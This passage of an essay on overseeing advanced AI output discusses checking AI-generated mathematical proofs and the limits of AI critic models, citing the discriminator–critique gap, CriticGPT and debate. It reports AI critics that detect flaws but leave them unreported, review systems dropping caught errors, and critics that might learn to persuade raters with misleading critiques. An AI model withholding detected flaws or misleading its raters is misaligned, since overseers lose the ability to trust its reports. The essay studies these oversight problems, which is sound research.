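The sign error fits the premise that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, since a specialist who is shown the line can presumably confirm the mistake much faster than they could read the whole paper. But the 17 changed manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, reflect only the errors found in the first few days. Mathematicians could hardly have read most of the proofs by then, so 2.4% is not an error rate.

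Reading the manuscripts is slow even for specialists. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven noteworthy, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected the results to take time to be accepted. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thought most of the results would turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

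In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic describes using GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic of the release. The model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. A non-specialist can't do much with this verdict, because the model may have found a real gap or may have failed to follow a correct argument by a stronger model. If it had named a line with the wrong sign, a specialist could have checked that line, but its advice to get an expert audit doesn't help the reader judge whether the result is correct.

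Even with a Lean proof, someone has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the original problem, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Small differences are easy to overlook. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks right can have a different meaning. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

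Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a different kind of mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result, on Navier–Stokes. The Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem may well be true, but someone reading the paper would not be reading the argument that the computer checked.

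The share of released results that are wrong also depends on the number of failed attempts. Suppose the model could really solve 340 of the 4,000 problems, and only 1% of its attempts at the other 3,660 produced a wrong proof that got past every check. OpenAI would then release about 377 results, and roughly 37 of them, or about a tenth, would be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders make estimates like this one.

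Test designers have adapted to the difficulty of checking advanced work. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the correctness of its model's attempts at ten research problems is hard to establish without expert review. For the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organisers look for unsolved questions where a program can verify a proposed solution. They say that people make mistakes when judging ordinary mathematical papers and that AI systems do not judge advanced material reliably enough to replace them.

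Some of the manuscripts that can't be checked now may become checkable. AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into formal ones, is changing mathematics, according to a November 2026 headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Programs can check formal proofs, so this should make mathematics easier to oversee. But no program can check in the same way whether a clinical trial asked the right question or whether an economic forecast rests on reasonable assumptions.

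### Flaws that a critic detects but does not report

Even a very capable critic is of limited use if it detects flaws but doesn't report them. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing how well one model could write an answer (as a generator), tell whether an answer contains a flaw (as a discriminator) and explain the flaw (as a critic). They trained the model on all of these tasks together, so the knowledge it used as a discriminator should also have been available to it as a critic.

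An accuracy score for yes-or-no verdicts is not directly comparable with a helpfulness score for critiques. The researchers therefore turned each ability into a way of choosing between two answers to the same question:

- For the generator, they take an answer at random.
- For the discriminator, they take the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- For the critic, the model criticises both answers, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers take the answer with the less severe valid criticism.

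They then measure how good the chosen answers are, for example by how often people prefer them to an ordinary answer from the same model. A random choice wins 50% of the time, counting ties as half. A perfect choice between two answers wins 75% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), because it ties when the ordinary answer is already the better of the two, which happens half the time, and wins otherwise. With *N* answers to choose from, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

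In a hypothetical result, the discriminator's choices win 62% of the time and the critic's 57%:

| How the answer is chosen | Win rate | Gain over a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | – |
| By the critic | 57% | 7 points |
| By the discriminator | 62% | 12 points |
| Perfectly | 75% | 25 points |

The five-point difference between the critic and the discriminator is the discriminator–critique gap. A positive gap suggests that the model can tell that some answers are worse but can't convince a person by pointing out a flaw.

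Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on summaries, the most realistic of their tasks, and it stayed about the same from their smallest model to their largest. The gap was also positive on 3-SAT, but negative on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading comprehension test. On most of the artificial tasks the gap may have shrunk as models grew, but on RACE the trend was the opposite. Overall, they saw no clear sign that critiques were catching up.

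The gap is an imperfect measure of what a critic leaves unsaid. When the researchers chose answers by their critiques, the model could raise objections it had little confidence in, and the person would discard the wrong ones. The discriminator had no such help. This advantage makes the gap look smaller, so the positive gap on summaries is more notable. On the other hand, the discriminator may have used clues that are not flaws. For example, it might have recognised the style of a contractor whose summaries were often poor, which a critic could not usefully report.

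These models are now very old, and they had learned to critique by imitating people. A 2026 result from peer review suggests that current systems can also fail to report errors they have detected, though for a different reason. In the test of AAAI's review system, the final reviews left out about 15% of the significance errors that an earlier stage had caught, assuming the final reviews added none that the earlier stage had missed. The system could evidently put these errors into words, so they were lost in the selection of what to include.

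Training can also make a critic report fewer of the problems it detects. CriticGPT without its search procedure was precise but caught fewer bugs, and McAleese and colleagues did not compare its critiques with its ability to tell buggy programs from correct ones. So it isn't clear whether it failed to detect the bugs it didn't report, or detected something but predicted that contractors would dislike the comment.

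The most difficult flaws may be those that a model detects but cannot describe. Saunders and colleagues warn that such flaws could keep the gap between what a model detects and what it can describe large, even after much effort. An unexplained warning is still useful when a domain expert can take a closer look, but it gives people nothing to check when no expert can judge the work.

### Reasons for hope and for doubt

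McAleese and colleagues call critic models "a promising start". They argue that models will keep improving while human intelligence will not, and that typical people already can't evaluate models' output consistently without help. Raters would therefore often miss more without a critic, even an imperfect one. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise, which is modest evidence that critics can keep pace. However, people judged whether the critiques were helpful, so the result covers only flaws that people could recognise.

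McAleese and colleagues list CriticGPT's single round of criticism as a limitation and think interactive methods may be much stronger. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. If one model gives a misleading argument, the other has a reason to expose it. They cite evidence that judges are more accurate when the debaters are more persuasive. This is encouraging because more persuasive models might instead have fooled people more often.

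But the experiments they cite mostly used questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The judges could have understood the stories, so a debater could have won by describing the right scene. Someone judging an advanced proof can have the full text and still not understand the line in dispute. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, for example, is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is withholding it until the committee is convinced that it is correct. Good results with hidden texts are therefore rather weak evidence about proofs like this.

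Doubters can point to shared blind spots. Models from different companies tend to make the same criticisms, and a critic built from the same model as the system it oversees may share even more of its misconceptions. Training can make this worse. Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, each in 10% of its answers, and no answer contains both. The critic catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Training on ratings made with the critic's help then removes errors in the same proportions:

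| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an easily caught error | 10% | 1% |
| Answers with a rarely caught error | 10% | 9% |
| Answers with either error | 20% | 10% |
| Critic's overall catch rate | 50% | 18% |

The model now makes half as many errors, but the critic's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 18%, even though the critic has not changed. A developer who still relied on the old figure would be far too confident in any answer the critic passed.

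Critics might also learn to persuade. When nobody can check the work, raters have no description of a known bug to guide them, so training would reward whichever critiques they believe. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. RLHF has made models' wrong answers more convincing to raters who are short on time, and it could plausibly do the same to wrong critiques.

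This hasn't clearly happened with CriticGPT, but it trained mostly on programs with known bugs. In the fact-checking experiments in the previous section, seeing only the model's evidence misled people less than seeing its reasoning, which also suggests some caution. Whether critiques help weaker judges probably depends on whether they contain evidence the judges can check for themselves.

### Experiments that would bear on the argument

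According to McAleese and colleagues, the ideal test of a critic would train one model on ratings that contractors made with the critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the quality of the programs the two models write. This would show whether catching more bugs during rating leads to a better model, or whether the critic's biases cancel the benefit. They did not run the test because of its cost. For the test to be informative about superhuman systems, specialists who take much longer than the contractors should judge the programs, since a model trained with the critic may have learned to make precisely the errors that the critic and the contractors both miss.

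Researchers could also train a critic only on errors that non-experts can confirm, then test it on errors that only specialists can. If its catch rate hardly fell from easy to moderate to difficult errors, it would be more reasonable to expect the critic to keep catching errors somewhat beyond the specialists' own level. If the rate fell steeply, a high score on ordinary code would be weak evidence that the critic could catch such errors. The test errors would have to differ in how hard they are to understand, not just to find, because a wrong digit on page 400 is hard to find but easy to confirm.

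Mathematics offers a way to score judgements that nobody can score today. Critics and mathematicians could record their verdicts on manuscripts without Lean proofs, stating which step they doubt and how confident they are. Researchers could score those verdicts as formal proofs or definite counterexamples appear. The results formalised first may be easier than the rest, and someone would have to check that each formal proof follows the manuscript's argument. Still, neither the critics nor the mathematicians would know the answer in advance, so this test would be closer to overseeing superhuman systems than planting errors in work that experts already understand is.

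Measuring the discriminator–critique gap again with current models would take fewer resources. Researchers could use long programs with known bugs, and ask each model to choose the better of two programs and explain what is wrong with the worse one. Using known bugs would avoid the summary task's weakness of relying on hurried people for the ground truth. Researchers should also vary the training reward, for instance by comparing critics rewarded for convincing non-experts with critics rewarded for pointing out real bugs. If the first group learned to leave out bugs that are hard to explain, the gap would widen even as non-experts rated their critiques more highly.
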